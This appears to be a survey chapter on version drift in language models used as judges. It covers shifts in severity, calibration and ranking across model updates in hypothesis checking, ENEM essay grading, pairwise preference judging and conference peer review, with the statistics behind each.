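Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) followed ChatGPT over a longer period in *Unstable Intelligence*. They collected 719 hypotheses from articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each was true or false. They judged the answers by whether the article's own data had supported the hypothesis. They ran the test with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. These are different models, but Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes the tools as free and commonly available, so the comparison roughly reflects what a non-paying user would have noticed.

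Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%. As with the prime numbers, a default answer accounts for most of the score. ChatGPT was right about only 13.6% of the unsupported hypotheses in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025, because it nearly always answered "true". Let $s$ be the share of hypotheses that were supported. Even if GPT-5 mini was right about every one of those, its accuracy would be

$$s + 0.164\,(1-s)$$

and this reaches 0.80 only if $s$ is at least 0.76. Answering "true" every time would therefore have scored at least 76%, about the same as GPT-3.5 and at most four points below GPT-5 mini.

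Cicek and colleagues adjust the 80% for chance and get 60%, but they assume chance agreement is 50%. With the actual rates, chance agreement is much higher and kappa is at most about 0.23.

In 2025, 13.2% of the hypotheses received a mixture of right and wrong answers over ten repetitions, down from 19.8% a year earlier. In each year, another 13.9% received ten wrong answers. The abstract describes consistency as poor because more than a quarter of the hypotheses (27.1% in 2025) received at least one wrong answer, but that share includes those answered wrongly all ten times, which is perfectly consistent.

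### Medical reviews that pool versions

Version drift also makes it harder to interpret the review articles that doctors rely on to summarise research. In 2026, Leung, Johnson and McRae published a review of language models in mental health care that combined the results of four studies under the label "GPT-4" and four under "GPT-3.5". In *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter published that October, Zhang (2026) objected that each group might contain several different models. The review covered studies from November 2022 to March 2026, and OpenAI released several snapshots of GPT-4 in that time. Zhang argued that the combined figure describes no single system that a clinician could use. It is even harder to tell which model was used in studies that reported only "ChatGPT", since OpenAI added GPT-4o to the free service in May 2024.

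Zhang also wrote that the review recorded only each model's name and type. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) say in *Authors’ Reply* that this is wrong, because an appendix gives the version and testing date wherever the original study reported them. They accept Zhang's main point, however, and say readers should treat the combined figure as an average over closely related models. Results varied widely between studies, but the review can't separate the effect of the version from that of the prompts, patients or tasks.

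The review's abstract reported that GPT-4 had the higher sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly identifies. A change in a model's default answer can raise this figure without making the model better at telling who is ill. If being composite were the condition, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 would have a sensitivity of 99.8%, but it would also wrongly flag 97.6% of the primes. A group of studies that happened to use a version inclined to say "yes" could show higher sensitivity for the same reason. Johnson and colleagues agree that they didn't formally test the difference between the two groups and that the difference doesn't show GPT-4 to be superior.

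Both sides want future studies to follow TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline that asks for a model's name, version and snapshot date. Johnson and colleagues also want researchers to report how they accessed the model and what prompts and settings they used. When an older study doesn't give the version, Zhang suggests using its publication date to narrow the possibilities, since an article published in September 2023 can't have used a snapshot released that November.

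## Essay grading across model versions

A model that marks essays may also, by default, score everything higher or lower than a reference, a tendency that education researchers call severity. If a new version is more severe than the old one, students' marks fall even though their writing hasn't changed. Students already rely on AI marks from tools such as Brasil Escola's *Correção da sua redação Enem 2026*, a free web page that instantly estimates an essay's score out of 1,000 in the ENEM, Brazil's main university entrance exam.

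### Twelve judges, 2,377 essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 LLM judges from four providers much as exam boards test human markers. The judges included five pairs of older and newer model versions. Each judge scored all 2,377 essays at least three times at a temperature of 0.7. Of these essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's ENEM exam, which awards up to 200 points in each of five areas, such as grammar and argument. The other 1,400 were English essays by American pupils, each with scores from two trained raters.

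Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and the rules of analysis before collecting any scores, but uploaded them to a public registry only after collection, so the only evidence that they came first is the study's own records. There are no English results for Claude Sonnet 4 because its provider cut off access after it had graded the Portuguese essays.

### Why correlation misses severity

On average, the most lenient judge of the ENEM essays, Llama 3.3 70B, scored them 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below. The two differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, but all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56.

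Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Adding the same number $c$ to every score leaves it unchanged:

$$\text{corr}(x,\, y + c) = \text{corr}(x,\, y)$$

In this invented example, both judges have a perfect correlation of 1 with the human marker.

| Essay | Human | Lenient judge (+30) | Harsh judge (−189) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 510 | 291 |
| B | 640 | 670 | 451 |
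| C | 760 | 790 | 571 |

A school could use either judge if it only wanted to know which essay was best. But if it set a pass mark of 600, the lenient judge would pass two of the essays and the harsh judge would pass none.

Trained human raters differ much less in severity than the judges do. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages were within 1% of the score range of each other, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges would be expected to span a wider range than two raters, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large. Rewording the Portuguese instructions left the judges in nearly the same order of severity (a rank correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English ones changed the order considerably (0.56). A judge's severity with one set of instructions may therefore not hold for another.

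### Five version changes

The table shows how much each new version's average ENEM score differed from the old one's. It also gives weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Unlike correlation, it usually falls when one rater is consistently harsher than the other.

| Versions | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa with human scores |
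|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

Sunkavalli used a permutation test to check that these shifts were more than noise. If two versions were equally severe, an essay would be as likely to gain points as to lose them, and ten essays would all lose points only once in 1,024 times. The full test randomly flips the signs of the essays' score changes, recalculates the average change and repeats this many times. With 977 essays, the random gains and losses almost cancel, so the recalculated averages are close to zero.

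Testing five pairs makes it more likely that at least one will show a large shift by chance. The test therefore compares each real shift with a threshold that the largest shift produced by random flipping across all five pairs would exceed only 1% of the time. All five real shifts exceeded this threshold, including the 19-point shift, which would make little difference to most students.

### The prediction that failed

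Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which severity would change while agreement with the human scores stayed the same. The test for "the same" was a change in weighted kappa of less than 0.02 in either direction, and none of the five pairs passed. Agreement demonstrably changed in four of them, although the change for Claude Opus was tiny.

Most of the judges were too harsh to begin with, so a more lenient version came closer to the human scores and agreed with them more, while a harsher version moved further away and agreed less. The Llama models were the exception. The older one was 30 points too generous and the newer one 40 points too harsh, so they were about equally far from the human scores, and weighted kappa hardly changed.

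The prediction failed partly because of the measure Sunkavalli chose. Correlation changed by no more than 0.03 in any pair, so a school that tracked only correlation would have seen almost no change when its judge became 133 points harsher.

### How an update can look like a decline

Suppose a school has a pass mark of 600 and uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade one year's essays. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 650 and a standard deviation of 180, about the same spread as the human scores in Sunkavalli's study. About 61% of the students pass.

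The next year's students write equally well, but the school has switched to Sonnet 4.6. If every score drops by 133 points, the average falls to 517 and the pass rate almost halves, to 32%. Teachers might blame the new textbook. If the school had instead switched from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite, a rise of 125 points would have lifted the pass rate to 83%, and the textbook would have looked like a great success.

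In the official Enem exam, two people grade each essay independently, and a third grades it if their totals differ by more than 100 points, according to NE10's *Como a redação do Enem 2026 será corrigida* (2026). The average gap between the two Sonnet versions is larger than that, but a school that uses one version at a time would never see both scores.

Changes in human marking can cause the same confusion. Exame's *Como funciona a correção da redação do Enem?* (2026) describes students' complaints that their 2025 essay scores were lower than in earlier years. The news site G1 reported, from confidential documents, that markers had received new criteria. Inep, which organises the exam, denies this. Regrading a sample of old essays under the current rules would help show whether the marking has become harsher.

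### Why averaging leaves the bias

Scoring each essay several times and averaging the results is a natural way to make a judge more reliable. It reduces the random part of the error but does nothing about severity. If $b$ is the judge's average bias, $\sigma_d^2$ the variance of its lasting disagreements with the human scores about particular essays, and $\sigma^2$ the variance between runs, the expected squared error after $k$ runs is

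$$b^2 + \sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

and only the last term shrinks. On the ENEM essays, the variance between runs averaged 1,877 across the judges, a standard deviation of about 43 points. Three runs reduce that to 25 points and a hundred runs to about 4, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 would still be 189 points too low.

Sonnet 4.6's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 243 points with three runs. If its scores varied between runs about as much as the average judge's, unlimited runs would reduce this only to about 242. Nine of the 12 judges met Sunkavalli's consistency standard with one run, and the other three needed two. Setting the temperature to 0 also did little to change severity, moving no judge's average by more than 9 points.

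### What calibration repaired

Calibration reduces the bias. The judge scores some essays that people have already marked, and the school uses the differences to correct the judge's later scores. The simplest correction is an offset, so if the judge scores 148 points too low on average, the school adds 148 to every score. A linear correction also stretches or squeezes the scale. Percentile matching replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score at the same percentile.

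Sunkavalli tested all three on essays that had not been used to work out the corrections. The last two columns give shares of all essays for Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper judges, with a pass mark of 600.

| Correction from 100 human-marked essays | Typical error, average of judges | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 points | 56% | 1% |
| Offset | 160 points | 10% | 16% |
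| Linear | 154 points | 10% | 16% |
| Percentile matching | 178 points | 14% | 14% |

Applying an offset based on as few as ten human-marked essays cut the typical error to 167 points. Using more essays soon stopped helping, and after calibration Nova Lite still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

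An offset changes every essay's score by the same amount, but a judge may be harsh on good essays and generous to poor ones. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Chance exaggerates this pattern, because very high marks are often partly luck and a second marker would tend to give a lower one. For the English essays, Sunkavalli avoided this problem by grouping essays by one rater's score and comparing the judges with the other rater. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, was absent from one and reversed in the other.

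The University of Cambridge reports a similar pattern in newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash tended to give middling marks to 761 undergraduate psychology essays, and were least accurate at the boundaries between degree classes. According to ai@cam, the Cambridge programme behind the research, the models placed essays in the same class as the human markers 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university.

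A correction also applies to only one model version. In a simulation of the switch from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, calibrating each version separately on 100 essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, and the remaining error was at most 13 points in 95% of cases. Detecting that a correction is out of date takes less work. Rescoring 20 fixed essays under both versions would have detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, though detecting the 19-point shift would have taken about 100 essays.

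### Do sub-scores measure separate skills?

Teachers may care more about the five sub-scores than the total, because the sub-scores show a student what to work on. They are less useful if the judge's overall impression of an essay affects all of them, which is known as the halo effect. Good writers tend to do well in every area, so Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality and the judge's severity. Any remaining correlation between a judge's sub-scores suggests a halo effect.

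When the judges and people scored the same English essays on the same traits, the judges looked better because their correlations were lower. The judges' median was 0.19 on one set, where the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on another, where the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. The planned comparison gave the opposite result, with an average correlation of 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for people, but it compared the judges' scores on Portuguese essays with human scores on English ones. Sunkavalli treats the question as open, partly because the human figures changed a great deal with the statistical model.

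Asking for each sub-score in a separate query roughly halved the judges' halo, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. But less correlated sub-scores are not necessarily more accurate, and the result doesn't show whether students got better advice from them.

### The quality of the human scores

The ENEM essays came from Essay-BR, a collection that Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura (2021) built from two websites where students submit practice essays for marking. For *A New Benchmark for Automatic Essay Scoring in Portuguese*, Silveira, Barbosa and Mauá (2024) had two experienced graders re-mark 386 essays from one of those sites. The graders' totals had a weighted kappa of 0.69 with each other but only 0.39 and 0.49 with the site's marks. The other site, Brasil Escola, supplied 3,772 of the 4,570 essays in the collection's first release. It has an unusually large share of high marks, perhaps because its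 markers are generous or because weak essays never appear there.

If the human marks are inflated, the judges look harsher than they are, and calibrating them to those marks would inflate their scores too. But inflation can't explain the whole pattern, because all 11 judges that scored the English essays were also harsher than the trained raters who marked those essays. The shifts between versions don't depend on the human marks, since they are differences between two models' scores for the same essays.

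Silveira and colleagues also found markers' comments left in the text of some Essay-BR essays, which could sway a judge. Results on practice essays may not carry over to the real exam. *Evaluating Automated Scoring Models on Official ENEM Essays* (Rossman, Silveira and Mauá, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's average weighted kappa was 0.43 on practice essays and 0.33 on a small set of official ones.

### Newer judges are not always harsher

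Sunkavalli accessed all 12 judges through the cloud platform Amazon Bedrock, so a shift could come from the new model or from a change in how the platform ran it. Zhang and Yang (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by using open models with fixed weights. They had older and newer versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral score several hundred machine-learning research proposals.

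One study tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter and found that Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. In a later test of commercial models, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, while DeepSeek's pro model was more lenient than its flash model by 0.42. Sunkavalli's five shifts also went in both directions, so a school can't predict the direction of the next one.

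Zhang and Yang also found changes that an offset can't correct. Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the ranking of some proposals changed. Calibrating the old scores can't reproduce the new ranking, because two proposals with the same old score may have different new ones. This change was probably an improvement, since Gemma 4 was far better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones in a test set. A team that switched to Gemma 4 would need to score its old proposals again.

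Mistral's update was worse because Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and no correction can recover differences that the scores no longer contain. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so someone who read a few of its reviews would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the same model scored computer code without trouble.

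### Judges that pick a winner

Severity matters less when a judge only picks the better of two answers, because it affects both. But replacing the judge can still change the result, and a newer or larger judge is not always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series on four sets of judgments. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one set and by less on another. No other single step in size or release reliably improved accuracy.

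The MiniMax updates may still have changed individual verdicts, since new mistakes and corrected ones can cancel out in an accuracy score. Yang and colleagues also found that repeated votes helped little, just as repeated scoring helps little with essays. Taking five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it made nearly the same mistakes each time.

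Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, examined how changing the judge affects a whole ranking of models. They had five judges choose between the answers in 4,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The answers came from nine models, so a ranking puts 36 pairs of models in order. Of the pairs of models compared directly, 23 had a statistically clear winner in the human votes.

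| Judge | Pairs of models in a different order from the human ranking | Clear results that matched the human winner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 of 36 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 of 36 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 of 36 | 7 of 14 |

The rank correlations range from 0.89 down to 0.17. Han and Kim had predicted a median above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The provider was a poor predictor of the result, because Anthropic's Haiku was closer to the human ranking than Anthropic's two larger models were. The human votes record what users liked, and the larger models may have put more weight on correctness than on presentation. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which could explain some or all of its poor result.

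Collecting more verdicts did not bring a judge into agreement with human voters when its preferences differed from theirs. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the human voters' choice in 22 of 23 pairs. Luna failed to do so in 16 of them, even with the largest available samples of up to 100 verdicts.

People who have no human votes to compare against often check one judge's conclusions with a judge from another provider. This worked well as a filter for Luna, since seven of the eight conclusions that Haiku confirmed were right, but it left the other 15 comparisons without an answer. The check added nothing for the two best judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, which agreed on all 23 comparisons, including the one they both got wrong.

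## Peer review across model versions

Scientific conferences use review scores to decide which papers to accept, so a change in how harshly a model scores papers can affect which ones get in. The temptation to use models for reviewing is strong in machine learning, where researchers publish mainly at conferences and organisers struggle to find enough reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, one of the largest of these conferences, received 24,661 submissions in 2026, up from 6,538 in 2023.

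### How conferences use language models

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, which gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation. In a voluntary survey, participants rated them above the human reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought they were more likely to overemphasise minor problems. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

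ICML 2026 tested two policies by randomly assigning some of its papers and reviewers to one or the other. The first banned language models. The second allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. Acceptance rates were almost identical, at 27.0% and 26.5%. But in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy said they had used one in a prohibited way. The experiment therefore measured the effect of rules that many reviewers broke, and it can't show what would happen if models judged the papers. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers because reviewers connected with them had broken the rules.

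ICLR allows limited AI help with reviews for its 2027 conference. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers to disclose that help and submit the assessment they originally wrote themselves. Authors could get AI feedback before submitting, but ICLR (2026) promised that reviewers would not see that feedback.

None of these schemes officially uses a model's score to decide on a paper, but reviewers can submit a model's score as their own. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. An AI-text detector had labelled 21% of them as fully AI-generated. If reviewers copy a model's rating along with its text, a new version of the model could shift the scores of thousands of papers at once.

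### Twenty models review the same papers

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that measured the size of such a shift. Twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed ICLR 2027 submissions after the conference had released the human reviews but before it made its decisions. Each model received the main text of a paper and ICLR's review form, with web access turned off. The form's ratings run from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and the accept share is the fraction of reviews with a rating of 3 or 4.

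All twenty models reviewed a sample of 24 papers, though a few reviews dropped out because the model seemed to recognise the paper.

| Reviewer | Released in 2026 | Accept share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 79% |
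| Gemini 4 Argon | September | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 17% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | 29% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | 4% |
| Human reviewers | | 31% |

Guo then registered a prediction that the accept share would fall by at least 25 percentage points on randomly drawn papers. On 183 of them, the share fell from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5, with 95 papers moving from accept to reject and none moving the other way. On 60 papers, it fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, with 32 papers moving from accept to reject and none moving the other way. The Gemini comparison is a less exact test of an update because Google released three Gemini 4 models, and the drop depends on which one a user switches to. On the original 24 papers, the drop was 46 points with Argon and 71 with either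 of the others.

Ordinary variation between runs can't explain changes this large. When Guo reran these four models on the original sample, one paper changed sides for each Opus version, three for Hydrogen and five for Flash. The Gemini changes went in both directions. Adding references and appendices also made little difference, with three models giving the same rating in 67 of 68 reviews.

The drift looks smaller on the rating scale. The twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of their 475 reviews of the original sample, whereas people gave a 1 or a 4 in about one review in six. If every rating of the 183 random papers had been a 2 or a 3, the average would have fallen only from 2.62 to 2.10. But a 2 means rejection and a 3 means acceptance, so a drop of about half a point removed more than four-fifths of the acceptances.

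### Changing the instructions

The standard prompt included a sentence reminding the model that most submissions are not accepted and telling it not to inflate or deflate its scores. Guo tested whether this sentence, or the software used to run the models, had caused the gap.

| Set-up | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 82% | 12% |
| No sentence about inflating or deflating scores | 95% | 21% |
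| Instruction to put about the top 30% on the accept side | 92% | 12% |
| One-line system prompt in place of the software's own | 57% | 12% |

On the papers that both versions reviewed, the gap was always at least 43 points. Stating an explicit acceptance rate widened it to 79 points. Opus 4.6 put 92% of the papers in what was supposed to be the top 30%. Each review was a separate run, so the model couldn't count the papers it had already accepted and had to guess how each paper compared with submissions it had never seen.

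OpenAI's models changed much less. They accepted between 0% and 29% of papers in every generation, and the share didn't change between versions in either the Terra or the Luna line. This is partly because a model that accepts almost no papers can't become much harsher. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of the 24 papers a 2, so its ratings provide little information about any particular paper.

### Separating the critique from the rating

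A reviewer reads a paper, writes a critique and turns that critique into a rating. A new version could be harsher because it writes more damaging critiques or because it gives a lower rating based on the same critique. To separate these possibilities, Guo took the critiques that Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had written about the same 79 papers and removed every score and every sentence about acceptance or rejection. Each version then turned both sets of critiques into ratings in new sessions, without seeing the papers.

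The table gives the resulting accept shares. The 49% comes from combining Guo's separate results for two batches of papers.

| Critiques written by | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 28% | 49% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

The two versions recommended acceptance in 65% and 14% of their own full reviews, a gap of −51 percentage points, which Guo splits into three terms.

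The critique term is the change in accept share when the later version's critiques replace the earlier version's, averaged over the two scorers. The share falls from 28% to 0% when Opus 4.6 scores and from 49% to 7% when Opus 5.5 scores. The scorer term is the change when the later version replaces the earlier one as scorer, averaged over the two sets of critiques. The share rises from 28% to 49% for the Opus 4.6 critiques and from 0% to 7% for the Opus 5.5 critiques. The verdict term reflects how much higher each version's accept share was in its full review than when it rated its own stripped critique. The gap was 37 points for Opus 4.6 (65 − 28) and 7 points for Opus 5.5 (14 − 7).

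$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{critique} &= \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0-28)+(7-49)\big] = -35\\
\text{scorer} &= \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(49-28)+(7-0)\big] = +14\\
\text{verdict} &= (14-7)-(65-28) = -30
\end{aligned}
$$

The critique, scorer and verdict terms sum to −51. They must match the total, because the critique and scorer terms always sum to the change in how the versions rate their own critiques (7 − 28 = −21), and the verdict term is whatever remains. The match is therefore no evidence that a model reviews papers in these separate steps.

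In the individual ratings, Opus 5.5's critiques were so unfavourable that even the lenient Opus 4.6 accepted no papers based on them. Opus 5.5 was the more lenient of the two when it had only a critique to go on. Opus 4.6's own reviews had been far more favourable than its written criticisms seemed to warrant.

Each version might have favored its own writing when scoring, so Guo also had GPT-6.1 Sol rate the critiques. It accepted 35% and 38% of the Opus 4.6 critiques in two runs and 1% of the Opus 5.5 critiques, which again gave a critique term of −35.

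Tone accounts for part of the effect. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 automated measures of review quality and found that 23 gave significantly different scores when reviews were reworded without changing their content. When another model rewrote Guo's critiques in neutral language, keeping each technical point, the critique term shrank from −35 to −24, so most of the effect remained without the harsh wording. The rewritten Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6.

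### When the scorer can see the paper

Rating a critique without the paper is an artificial task, so Guo repeated the experiment with the paper included for the Opus pair and for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Guo tested the Gemini pair only without the paper. All figures are in percentage points.

| Pair and number of papers | Scorer sees | Gap | Verdict | Critique | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
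| Opus, 22 | Critique only | −68 | −39 | −47 | +17 |
| Opus, 22 | Critique and paper | −68 | −18 | −36 | −14 |
| GPT, 24 | Critique only | −25 | −21 | −4 | 0 |
| GPT, 24 | Critique and paper | −25 | +9 | −21 | −12 |
| Gemini, 24 | Critique only | −71 | −21 | −51 | +1 |

When Opus 4.6 rated its own critiques with the paper in view, it accepted 64% of the papers, up from 36% without the paper. Much of its earlier generosity therefore came from merits it saw in the paper but left out of the critique. The scorer term also changed sign, with Opus 5.5 becoming the harsher scorer. These are averages over a small sample. The critique term also depended heavily on the scorer, at −50 when Opus 4.6 read the critiques alongside the papers and −23 when Opus 5.5 did.

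Chen, Yu and colleagues propose having a model score the text of human reviews and flag reviewers whose own ratings don't match. The change of sign matters here because replacing the model could raise or lower those scores, depending on whether the model also reads the papers.

### Similar rankings, different cut-offs

After each review, the model estimated the paper's percentile among all ICLR 2027 submissions. On 57 further papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, but Opus 4.6 accepted 58% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 14%. The two versions broadly agreed on which papers were better, but Opus 5.5 applied a higher standard for acceptance.

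The ranking of the papers changed somewhat. Two runs of the same version had correlations of 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5, though on the original 24 papers. Rankings changed more in other product lines, with a correlation of only 0.10 between GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna. An update can therefore change the ranking substantially even if the accept share stays at zero, as it did for Luna.

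Guo worked out each version's implied cut-off, the percentile that best separates its 3s from its 2s. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above the 42nd percentile. Opus 5.5's cut-off was higher, at about the 52nd, and it also placed the typical paper lower. The two Gemini models had similar cut-offs (the 60th and 62nd percentiles), but their placement of the median paper fell from the 75th percentile with Flash to between the 56th and 57th with Hydrogen.

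A low cut-off can make a model look lenient on one set of papers and strict on another. Opus 4.6 placed the median paper at the 35th percentile in an older set, whose decisions were already public, and at the 55th in the new sample. Its cut-off lies between the two, and it accepted 28% of the older papers it did not claim to recognise, compared with 82% of the new ones. Similarly, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, found no significant difference between Opus 4.6's ratings and human ones on rejected papers or ordinary accepted papers from ICLR 2026, but Opus 4.6 was harsher than people on the best papers, those chosen for talks. A team that had tested it only on the best papers would not have expected the accept shares Guo found.

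One remedy is to ignore the ratings and have each version accept the top 30% of papers by its own percentiles. On 56 papers, this raised the number of verdicts on which the two Opus versions agreed from 32 to 46.5 (the half comes from averaging over ties). Each version accepted 17 papers, about 12 of which the other also accepted. But the new cut-offs did not reliably bring the verdicts closer to the initial human scores.

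The percentiles can also contain information that the ratings lack. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the older papers, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings had an AUC of 0.49 and its percentiles had an AUC of 0.66. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) likewise found that GPT-5.5 ordered papers fairly well but rejected far too many at its default cut-off.

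### Whether the later version is a better reviewer

Opus 5.5 may be right more often, in which case the fall in acceptances is an improvement. It lists more than twice as many weaknesses as Opus 4.6, and the extra ones don't seem to be invented. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the listed weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and judged that the text supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 therefore probably raises about twice as many valid points, but the check didn't measure whether those points are serious enough to justify rejection.

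A stricter reviewer was also needed. Across all initial ICLR 2027 reviews, people gave a 3 or a 4 in about 24%, so Opus 4.6's 62% on random papers was much too high. Opus 5.5's 10% is closer but too low. (The tested papers all had public preprints, and such papers tend to have slightly higher human ratings.)

Guo compared models with human reviewers on papers that had three human reviews. The average rating from two reviewers was the reference, and the third reviewer was compared with the models. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated with the reference at 0.44, and the third reviewer's ratings correlated with it at 0.23. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.21 runs from −0.01 to +0.42, so the model might be no better than a single reviewer or far better. On 119 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each had a correlation 0.17 higher than the third reviewer's, but the intervals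 for these differences also include zero.

Percentiles can make finer distinctions than a four-point rating, which might have given the models an advantage. When Guo reduced the percentiles to four levels, Opus 5.5's lead was 0.22, with an interval from +0.02 to +0.42. This is modest evidence that Opus 5.5 ranks papers better than one human reviewer does. That is a low standard, because one reviewer's rating correlated with the average of the other two at only 0.20 across 36,464 submissions.

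This comparison also doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is better than Opus 4.6. On the original 24 papers, their ratings correlated almost equally with the average human rating (0.43 and 0.44). The sample is too small to rule out a real difference, but there is no sign that the stricter version ranks papers more as people do. Greater knowledge doesn't necessarily explain a gap between versions either. When Zhang and Yang gave older and newer Qwen and Gemma judges the same factual notes about each research proposal, the gap in their scores barely changed.

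Award-winning papers offer a way to check whether the newer models' strictness is justified. Counting only the award papers that each model did not recognise, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a score of 1 or 2 to 16 of 20, GPT-6 Astra to 18 of 20, and Opus 5.5 to 7 of 12. Award committees are unlikely to be wrong about most of their choices, so the models were probably too strict. Models also disagreed about how much the same fault mattered. Four models noticed that the abstract of an ICML 2026 outstanding paper did not match a later section, but two gave the paper a 4, one a 3 and one a 2.

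The best evidence for models as reviewers concerns the text of their reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews of 124 draft papers by Claude Opus 4.8 and by well-paid human experts. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair, and three former journal editors did so 87% of the time on a sample of ten pairs. Reviewers were told to give comprehensive, constructive advice and not to focus on whether a paper met a particular standard. A model that excels at this kind of review can still have an arbitrary cut-off for acceptance. Opus 4.8 had an accept share of 54% in Guo's main sample, and its successor two months later had 17%.

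A rule based on Opus 4.6's ratings would stop working with Opus 5.5, even if the newer version is better in every respect. If a conference flagged papers rated below 3 for extra scrutiny, Opus 4.6 would flag 4 of 22 papers in the main sample and Opus 5.5 would flag 21 of 24.

### The same reviewer for every paper

Baumann and colleagues argue that conferences should not let current AI systems write reviews. They say automated review must at least preserve the variety of expert opinion and prevent authors from raising their scores without improving the science.

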